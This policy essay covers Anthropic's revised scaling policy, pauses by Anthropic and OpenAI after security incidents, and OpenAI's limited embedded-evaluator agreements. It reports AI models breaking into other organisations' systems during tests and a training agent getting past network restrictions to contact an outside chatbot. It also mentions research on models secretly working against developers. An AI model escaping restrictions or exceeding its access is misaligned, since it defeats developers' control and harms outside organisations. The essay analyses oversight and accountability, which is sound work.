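Anthropic had promised to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

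Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might not make anyone safer, because less careful developers would continue and determine how fast the field moves. This is a stronger argument than saying that safeguards are expensive. If Anthropic stops for six months and its rivals release the same abilities with weaker safeguards, the public may face more risk than if Anthropic had continued.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". The new condition makes a pause much less likely. Suppose three companies are within two months of one another, and each would pause only with a lead of at least six months. None would pause, however dangerous the next model is, even if all three would prefer that everyone stopped. Under the policy, Anthropic also judges its own lead, and the company benefits commercially if it decides that the lead is too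 small.

The argument about rivals is also hard to test, because nobody can observe what they would have done if Anthropic had paused. If an operator made the same argument, a review body would ask for evidence that the harm would happen anyway. Anthropic could offer some evidence, such as how soon rivals have matched its earlier models and what safeguards those rivals used.

### The pauses of August and September

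Six months after Anthropic gave up its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some work until they had better safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks and covered work to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

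Anthropic announced similar steps on 31 August, after disclosing break-ins by its own models during security tests. It halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In the same period, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

That move suggests that any earlier shortage of safety staff was at least partly a matter of priorities, because Anthropic had the engineers but was using them to build products. Some of them probably needed time to learn the new work, so the move didn't immediately add 150 security experts. A benefits office would have the same difficulty if it retrained its claims officers as case reviewers. But when any operator says it is short of safety staff, a review body can reasonably ask how many of its people are working on new features.

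The pauses also show that companies can stop work in a competitive industry. Each company stopped only the work it considered most dangerous, so neither had to abandon AI development. The benefits office does something similar when it gives its AI system fewer cases.

These pauses are weaker evidence that companies will stop in time. Both companies acted after their models had already broken into other organisations' systems, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI resumed its largest planned run, an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that its safeguards were ready before it restarted. The second incident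 doesn't prove that it restarted too early, since new safeguards might also have failed after a longer pause.

An advance commitment would be easier to check. Before a training run, a company could state which events would make it stop, what it would have to repair, and who outside the team would test the repair. The benefits office made a similar commitment when it set the monthly error count at which it would restore full review.

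### What outside evaluators can do

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published principles for such work, including time for the company to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

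That delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify if an evaluator finds that the company skipped a promised test, because publishing that finding wouldn't help an attacker.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi sets out the terms of those agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

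| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Bad behaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Covers one run, less than METR had proposed |
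| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators can see more than outsiders usually do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December, with access to models' raw written reasoning and at least one unreleased model. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR also accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

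Apollo and Transluce also have some protection against censorship. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both can tell readers how removals affected their conclusions, and Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce's full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes there too.

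However, this falls well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any further access. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, and no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which carries a report by the US broadcaster NPR. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

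Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI criticised the terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the auditors had to, given Altman's pledge. The three know the subject well because they worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. They are also in dispute with OpenAI, which reportedly dismissed them over how they shared information with an outside partner. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

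The most important gap is that none of the four evaluators will, as thezvi points out, check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator who did could compare the promised length of a safety test with the actual length, which would have helped settle the argument of 2025.

Other companies have allowed outside assessment on similar terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and information about how it monitored them, then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals rather than before each release, which helps with risks from models that companies use internally and may never sell.

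### Who can refuse

An evaluator can embarrass a company but can't stop it from releasing a model. Transluce's published terms don't require OpenAI to wait for Transluce's report, so OpenAI could release a model in week two of the six-week pilot. By contrast, an American nuclear plant needs its regulator's approval before it can run with a smaller control room crew.

The Safety and Security Committee is the closest thing OpenAI has to a review body. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee will receive Transluce's full findings, so it will have evidence that the company's managers didn't write. But its members sit on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so they are less independent than a regulator.

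OpenAI links the new assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September. The accord provides for an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court may take years to rule on these allegations, but it can order OpenAI to hand over internal records that the company's evaluators can't see, including messages in which staff discussed how much testing they had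 time for.
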